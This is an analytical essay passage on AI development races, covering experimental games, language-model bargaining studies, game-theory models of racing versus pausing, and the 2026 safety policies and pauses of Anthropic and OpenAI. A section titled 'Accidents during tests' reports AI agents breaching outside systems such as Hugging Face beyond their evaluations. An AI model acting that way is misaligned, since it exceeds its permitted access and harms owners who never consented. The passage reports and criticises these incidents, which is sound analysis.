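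AI systems may eventually play such games on people's behalf. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which studies language models in a game about a shared risk, cites evidence that people who delegate to artificial agents succeed more often. It also cites a study of 35 open models whose decisions in such a game were far from the best for the group. These findings are compatible, because an agent that follows a sensible plan chosen by a person can behave differently from a model that forms its own plan.

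### Votes and vetoes

None of these games let players vote on a binding ceiling. Ghidoni and colleagues describe Weitzman's proposal for a treaty established by vote, but they tested voluntary payments because later climate negotiations have mostly relied on voluntary pledges.

Judging by the payoffs of the Bologna game, simple majority rule would produce the best level, 6, if everyone voted for the level they preferred and obeyed the result. Four of the six teams would vote to raise the level from 2 to 6, and only two would vote to go further. If raising the level took three quarters of the votes, four teams would be too few and the level would stop at 2. The teams would then earn 652 tokens in total, or 91% of the best total, as long as some of them, such as the two that prefer 10, shared the production. That is better than free driving, even though the three-quarters rule is wrong for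 this game, in which too much is no worse than too little.

Theory also predicted 716 tokens for side payments, but they yielded 633 in practice, so these figures don't prove that votes would work. Voting is simpler for the players because they don't have to find a price or choose whom to pay, and the success of the short menu suggests that this helps.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, compared voting rules using a language model, GPT-4.1, in place of people. It acted for three groups, with a separate representative for each, and Ali told every representative to earn as much as it could for the group it spoke for. The first representative asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. In 12 games under two conditions, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all 15 at some group's expense. Unanimity passed only two offers, both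 of which benefited everybody.

Ali then studied why so many agreements were missed under unanimity, in 60 games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Two of the four plans would have benefited all three groups, so a random choice would have been one of these about half the time. The proposer had been told that it needed three votes, and the representative who stood to lose had always requested a plan that helped everyone, yet the proposer offered such a plan in only 6 of the 60 games. When it was also shown how many groups would gain under each plan, it did so in 31. The voters accepted all 37 of these offers, and whenever a group would have lost points under an offer, its representative voted against it.

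The veto therefore protected the weakest party, and a simple piece of information restored many of the lost agreements. Majority rule let two groups enrich themselves at the expense of the third, and small holders could face the same danger if a majority set the limit on risk. With three voters, a three-quarters rule requires unanimity, since two votes are not enough. These games involved no risk of disaster and only two models. They also tested bargaining over who gets what, which a vote on a single ceiling for everyone would partly avoid.

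Someone also has to propose a ceiling. *Groups are more Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2023) found in laboratory experiments that groups interfere with other people's choices less than individuals do. Group members tended to avoid proposing an intervention even when they would have intervened on their own. This is weak evidence about AI, because restricting someone's choices is easier to justify when those choices endanger everyone else. Still, a committee of cautious people might end up with a higher ceiling than most of them would choose alone.

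### Half a cent per token

The Bologna teams played for tokens worth half a euro cent each. Free driving cost a cautious team about 60 tokens (30 cents) a round compared with a world without the technology. Participants went home with about 20 euros, including a fee for turning up. Nobody could lose anything that mattered, and each round began with a fresh 150 tokens.

Games like these show the effect of a rule well because researchers can change the rule and hold nearly everything else constant. They show that the boldest can set the level for everyone even when all the players understand the payoffs, see the results and bear one another no ill will. They also show that a remedy that works in theory can fail for ordinary reasons, such as badly priced offers.

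These experiments cannot show how many reckless holders of AI power there are. In the cooling games, the researchers assigned a third of the players a preference for the highest level, so the results have no bearing on Christiano's claim that people who want a catastrophe are a greater danger than people who are careless about one. The gambling game is more informative because the players acted on their own appetite for risk, but students playing for about $20 may be bolder with tokens than they would be with lives. People who rise to run governments or AI companies, however, may be bolder than students.

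Real stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A free driver in the cooling game gets the level it wants and suffers nothing from the excess, whereas someone who risks extinction also risks dying, which should make most people more careful. But the gains from controlling advanced AI would also be far larger than a few dozen tokens, which could tempt others to take more risk. The participants in the scenario studies by Lewis and colleagues were professionals who face comparable decisions at work, but they only had to say what they would do.

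Repetition is the hardest feature of these experiments to apply to an irreversible danger, because a principal deciding whether to risk a catastrophe is in the position of a player in the first round. In the Bologna game with cancelling, losses from missing the best level were largest in the early rounds and shrank as teams gained experience, though they never disappeared. In the Wyoming game in which the highest choice counted, most of the cases in which the wrong player set the level came in the first half.

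## Whether competition makes cautious actors reckless: models and the record of AI developers

The cooling experiments assigned each player a preference, so they could not show where a willingness to take risks comes from. The ruler who accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe might do so even without a rival. A firm might take the same risk only because it expects a rival to take it first, and would gladly stop if the rival stopped too. An agreement among rivals could restrain that firm, but the ruler would break it.

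### Why a worse disaster need not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two rivals developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. One rival deploys its system first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the chance that the system is safe, I the leader's cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each rival suffers if it is unsafe. The follower gets a fraction S of the value. The expected payoffs are then:

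- leader: (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I
- follower: S × πV − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both rivals. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this loss and leaves (1 − 2S) × πV − I. Each rival therefore prefers to go first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

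Suppose V is 30, I is 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and S is 0 because the winner takes everything. If D is 200, the leader expects 27 − 20 − 10 = −3 and the follower expects −20. The leader expects to lose by deploying, but would expect to lose 17 more by following. If D rises to 2,000, the leader expects −183 and the follower −200, so the difference is still 17.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which a rival deploys despite expecting a loss. The table shows how this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

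| The system's value must exceed | If D is 200 | If D is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before each rival prefers going first to following | 11 | 11 |
| Before the leader expects a gain | 33 | 233 |
| Before the two rivals together expect a gain | 56 | 456 |

The last row counts the catastrophe twice, once for each rival. So a leader that waited until it expected a gain for itself would still deploy too early for the two rivals combined. Neither rival counts the harm to people outside the race, which would add far more to the total.

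Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect peace to continue, so only attacking brings the harm of a nuclear war, and the greater that harm, the less attractive attacking becomes. In his AGI race, the rival deploys anyway, so holding back brings no safety. He therefore expects a limited AI disaster to change little, unless it leads governments to change what the rivals stand to gain or lose.

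Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a firm thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it has an extra reason to go first, worth D × (0.9 − 0.8), or 20 if D is 200. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this example, the premium would lead the firm to deploy even a system worth nothing, because the firm would expect to lose 30 by leading and 40 by following. The premium grows with D, so a firm that expects a catastrophe to do more damage has a stronger reason to hurry.

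Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. One of them could be right, in which case his haste would make the world safer. But they cannot all be the safest, and if each hurries because he trusts himself most, the whole race speeds up.

### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a more hopeful result. It models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. A state that paused can still win, and its system then causes no catastrophe, whereas a winner that raced causes one 15% of the time.

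A state gets 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe defeat, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. The stronger state is more likely to win if both make the same choice, and racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. The size of that improvement depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

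With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states that both pause each have a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If the rival pauses, pausing is better if C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

A defeated state gets 0 here, so C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap between defeat and victory. Most people would probably put human extinction well above 1.6 on that scale, but a government that regards defeat as almost the end of its country might not.

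Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so both will pause if each trusts the other to pause, and both will race if they don't. Roussel and colleagues call this range Trust. Below it, in Preemption, each state races whatever the other does. Above it, in Safe Harmony, both pause.

A large gap between the states creates a fourth pattern, called Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, since that raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. The weaker state creates all the danger, as one would expect from Finnveden's remark about small groups and public goods.

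Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, however, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad, and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The 15% is a judgement within this range. The surveys also asked about AI in general, not about how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

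Their formulas show what happens if the figure is wrong. The table keeps the two states equal and changes only the chance that a state causes a catastrophe if it races and wins.

| Chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and C is above | Pausing pays even if the rival races and C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

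A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a pause by one state alone harder. This is because the model ties risk to speed, so a state that skips more precautions also gains a bigger lead. At all three levels, there is a range in which trust decides the outcome.

A smaller prize also helps. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds at 15% fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.2) lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

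Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. They also cite a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, and their companies kept building stronger systems. This fits Tan's account at least as well as theirs, since in his model a rival can sincerely fear the catastrophe and still want to go first.

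Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the paper. In their model, each state chooses once, although real states could watch each other and adjust. The race ends when one side wins, so a beaten state never builds a dangerous system of its own. The researchers also expect a pause to become harder to sustain with more than two players.

### What one rival's restraint changes

The two models differ on whether one rival's restraint reduces the danger. Tan assumes that the other rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so restraint does not reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause does reduce it. With two equal states and a 15% risk, pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 12 percentage points if the rival also pauses, and by about 3 if it races.

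With this effect added to Tan's example, going first is worth 17 − r × D more than following, where r is the fall in the chance of catastrophe when one rival holds back. If r is one percentage point and D is 200, going first is still better by 15. If D is 2,000, it is worse by 3, and the rival holds back. A bad enough catastrophe therefore deters a rival whose restraint makes even a small difference. When r is zero, a worse catastrophe has no effect. If the rival believes that someone more careless would take its place, r is negative, and a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to go first.

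Tan defends his assumption that each rival treats the other's speed as given on the grounds that his rivals are already racing, whereas those in a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) choose before a race begins. The RAND study finds that mutual restraint can hold if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's assumption is reasonable for the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, but less convincing over several years, during which rivals can see one another slow down. In Tan's model, more time for research makes the system safer, so a delay by both rivals would reduce the danger for both.

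Tan thinks voluntary pauses will fail, so his remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that the leader loses if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as careful as someone who counted both rivals' losses, the deposit would have to be twice D, the cost of global ruin, or 400 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, but a smaller deposit would still raise the value at which rivals start to race. The leader forfeits the money for deploying without a certificate even if no disaster follows, so the deposit limits risk and goes further than a rule against harm.

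The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower in the example were guaranteed 40% of the value, the rivals would wait until V reached 56, the level that suits them both. If the follower were guaranteed half, going first would bring only the extra cost of deploying.

Share preservation could also reduce the motive to race, a benefit the earlier arguments did not include. If every principal kept its present share whoever built the decisive system, nobody could raise its share by building it first, and a firm that races only out of fear of losing would have no reason to race. The guarantee would have to be credible before anyone knew who would win, and it would have to bind a winner who might be strong enough to ignore it. It would not deter the ruler, who likes the gamble for its own sake.

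### Anthropic's dropped pledge

AI developers have had to decide what r is in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy on catastrophic risk in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one needed, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic set this limit on risk for itself, and it applied whatever rivals did.

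Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

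This is a claim that r is negative. Suppose that three laboratories each run a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a joint chance of 5.9%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the joint chance falls to 4%. The pause backfires only if the risk from each of the other two then rises above about 3%. That could happen if the paused firm's customers and engineers moved to them, or if they had relied on its safety research. But they might also feel less hurried with one fewer competitor. Anthropic gave no estimate, so its argument shows that a lone pause could make things worse but not whether it usually would.

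Anthropic retained some promises to delay what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. These promises depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
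| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The list contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, which is the case that most worries people who think about races. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, Anthropic will pause from a position of strength, as the leader does in Subversion, and will pause if everyone else does, as in Trust, but it has reserved the right to race in Preemption. A reckless laggard can also end a cautious leader's restraint by catching up, because the promise made from a position of strength then lapses.

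A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and wrote that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so from the start. The complaint matters for more than honesty because, where trust decides whether rivals pause, a firm's promises are useful only if the others believe them, and withdrawing one pledge makes the next less believable. In Anthropic's defence, a promise to pause alone whatever the sacrifice would also have become hard to believe as the sacrifice grew, and the company might have broken it in the middle of a crisis.

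The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) kept the reasoning about rivals almost word for word. Both versions state that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. They add that if this happens through national laws, countries should try to harmonise them. Anthropic thus asks for a limit that binds every developer instead of accepting one that binds only itself.

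### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on its rivals, though with tighter conditions. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. A system at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements.

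OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the policy, repeats these conditions in plainer words.

OpenAI may therefore lower its standards only after a rival has done so, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation. Public notice also lets outsiders object. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it compares OpenAI's system with a world that the careless rival has already made more dangerous. The promise to stay ahead of that rival still allows OpenAI's standards to fall to just above those of the most careless developer. If four firms adopted the same clause, a fifth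 firm with poor safeguards could lead all four to lower theirs almost to its level.

### The pauses of 2026

Rivalry does not always keep a leading developer from stopping work while others continue. OpenAI did so twice within a few months. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks and kept its largest planned such run on hold. Many projects involving Astra, an upcoming model, also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that this work could not proceed until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

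OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be able to do great damage as a hacking tool. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Later that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

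Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The company told TechCrunch it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

These pauses are good evidence against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice. OpenAI paused even though, as Altman and Brockman wrote, it did not know whether other labs followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed training a few months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that other things could also make it stop.

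These pauses are weaker evidence that developers would stop for a danger that everyone shares. A firm whose AI agents attack other companies can expect lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators. In Tan's model, this kind of harm to the firm itself restrains the leader, but a shared catastrophe does not. The pauses were also short. A firm can make up for a few lost weeks, while a state that pauses in the model of Roussel and colleagues may cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The public also hears about pauses only when companies disclose them, and never hears about pauses that a company considered and rejected.

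OpenAI's written rules already required safeguards during the development of Critical systems, and its researchers paused work in August when they thought Astra might be one. Because the rule was based on what the model could do, it limited a risk before the model had hurt anyone. But OpenAI could rewrite the rule at any time, and Free Press Journal reported that month that a rewrite was under way.

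### Accidents during tests

OpenAI adopted its stricter approach after an accident had already affected outsiders. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test of an unreleased model. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. InfoCom reports that, in a separate case, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

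These intrusions happened when agents went beyond the tests or training that companies were running, and no developer ordered them. The harm from a break-in falls first on the system's owner, who has to find out what the intruder reached and repair the damage. The owners gained nothing from the tests that they could not have gained by reading about them, and nobody had asked whether they would accept the risk.

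The companies look more like the overconfident laboratory than the ruler. Business Today reports that the breach made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak. A company that misjudges a danger can correct itself when evidence arrives, and OpenAI did tighten its rules. Rivalry may still have contributed, though the reports do not establish that it did. A hurried team spends less time checking that its test environment is sealed.

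Some of the danger came from safety testing itself. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of a model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, to find out what a hostile user could extract from the model. Free Press Journal notes that models are especially capable of planning and carrying out attacks when developers lower their safeguards. A shared limit that required such tests without requiring secure places to run them could therefore cause additional accidents.

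These cases are also evidence about whether accident or intent is the greater danger. At least two of the most closely watched AI companies had systems reach outside their test environments, although both employ many people to prevent that. Accidents with AI agents are therefore not rare. None of the known accidents came near a catastrophe, and the victims could recover, so they are weak evidence of how often an accident would kill everyone.

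Under a rule against harm, Hugging Face could claim its losses in the July breach from OpenAI, which might be enough for a break-in of this size. A limit on risk-taking would have forbidden OpenAI to run the test until it had shown that the agents could not get out, and would have applied equally to the tests that happened to go well.

Tan predicted that small disasters would not slow the race. Events in the summer of 2026 only partly support this. Companies paused, but temporarily and each on its own terms, and none gave up building stronger systems. Tan made an exception for disasters that lead rivals to change the rules for everyone, and some developers began asking for such changes in the autumn.

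### Proposals for a common limit

In September, OpenAI called for international standards in a blog post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision should rest on human control and informed democratic choices. The standards would define what counts as good evidence of safety and how rigorous safeguards must be. OpenAI expected them to help solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A ban until safety is shown would limit risk, but OpenAI did not state how small a risk would count as safe.

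On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay asking developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress. He also asked them to agree on how much their monitoring of their systems must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles. The first is that the industry should limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. They wrote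 that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

InfoCom reports that Amodei had presented proposals a few hours earlier for laws on the pace of development of the most advanced systems. The heads of two leading rivals had asked for restraint on the same day. Both proposals aim at risk, because they would restrain development before any damage occurs. OpenAI's would limit capability, which is only a rough guide to risk, and it would not divide the permitted risk among developers, so a hundred firms could each stay below the threshold and together still endanger everyone.

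OpenAI proposes to define the thresholds by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight on average has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. The measure has serious weaknesses, some of which Pachocki acknowledged. It is hard to compare across laboratories. It also misses improvements from techniques such as reasoning through a problem in steps, so a firm could stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable in other ways. OpenAI published its scores over time, but they come from the company's internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them.

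Publishing even accurate figures on progress has uncertain effects on a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm rivals while everyone is far from a decisive system, because a leader that can see it has time will use that time for safety. Near the end, however, a laggard that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a shared prize. Neither OpenAI's principles nor Anthropic's policy includes one, and Altman and Brockman want companies to keep competing commercially while they work on common standards.

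InfoCom points out that OpenAI's text leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Without enforcement, the most careless developer again has great influence, particularly if others make their caution depend on its behaviour. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of complying, and each will comply only if the other nine do, the chance that the agreement holds is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

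Promises to stop if rivals stop help to separate firms that race out of fear from those that think the risk is worth taking. A firm that would keep such a promise loses little by making it publicly and letting inspectors check. Agreement alone is weak evidence of caution, since a reckless firm can sign and cheat. But a firm that refuses to stop even if all its rivals would stop and accept inspection cannot blame them for the risks it takes.
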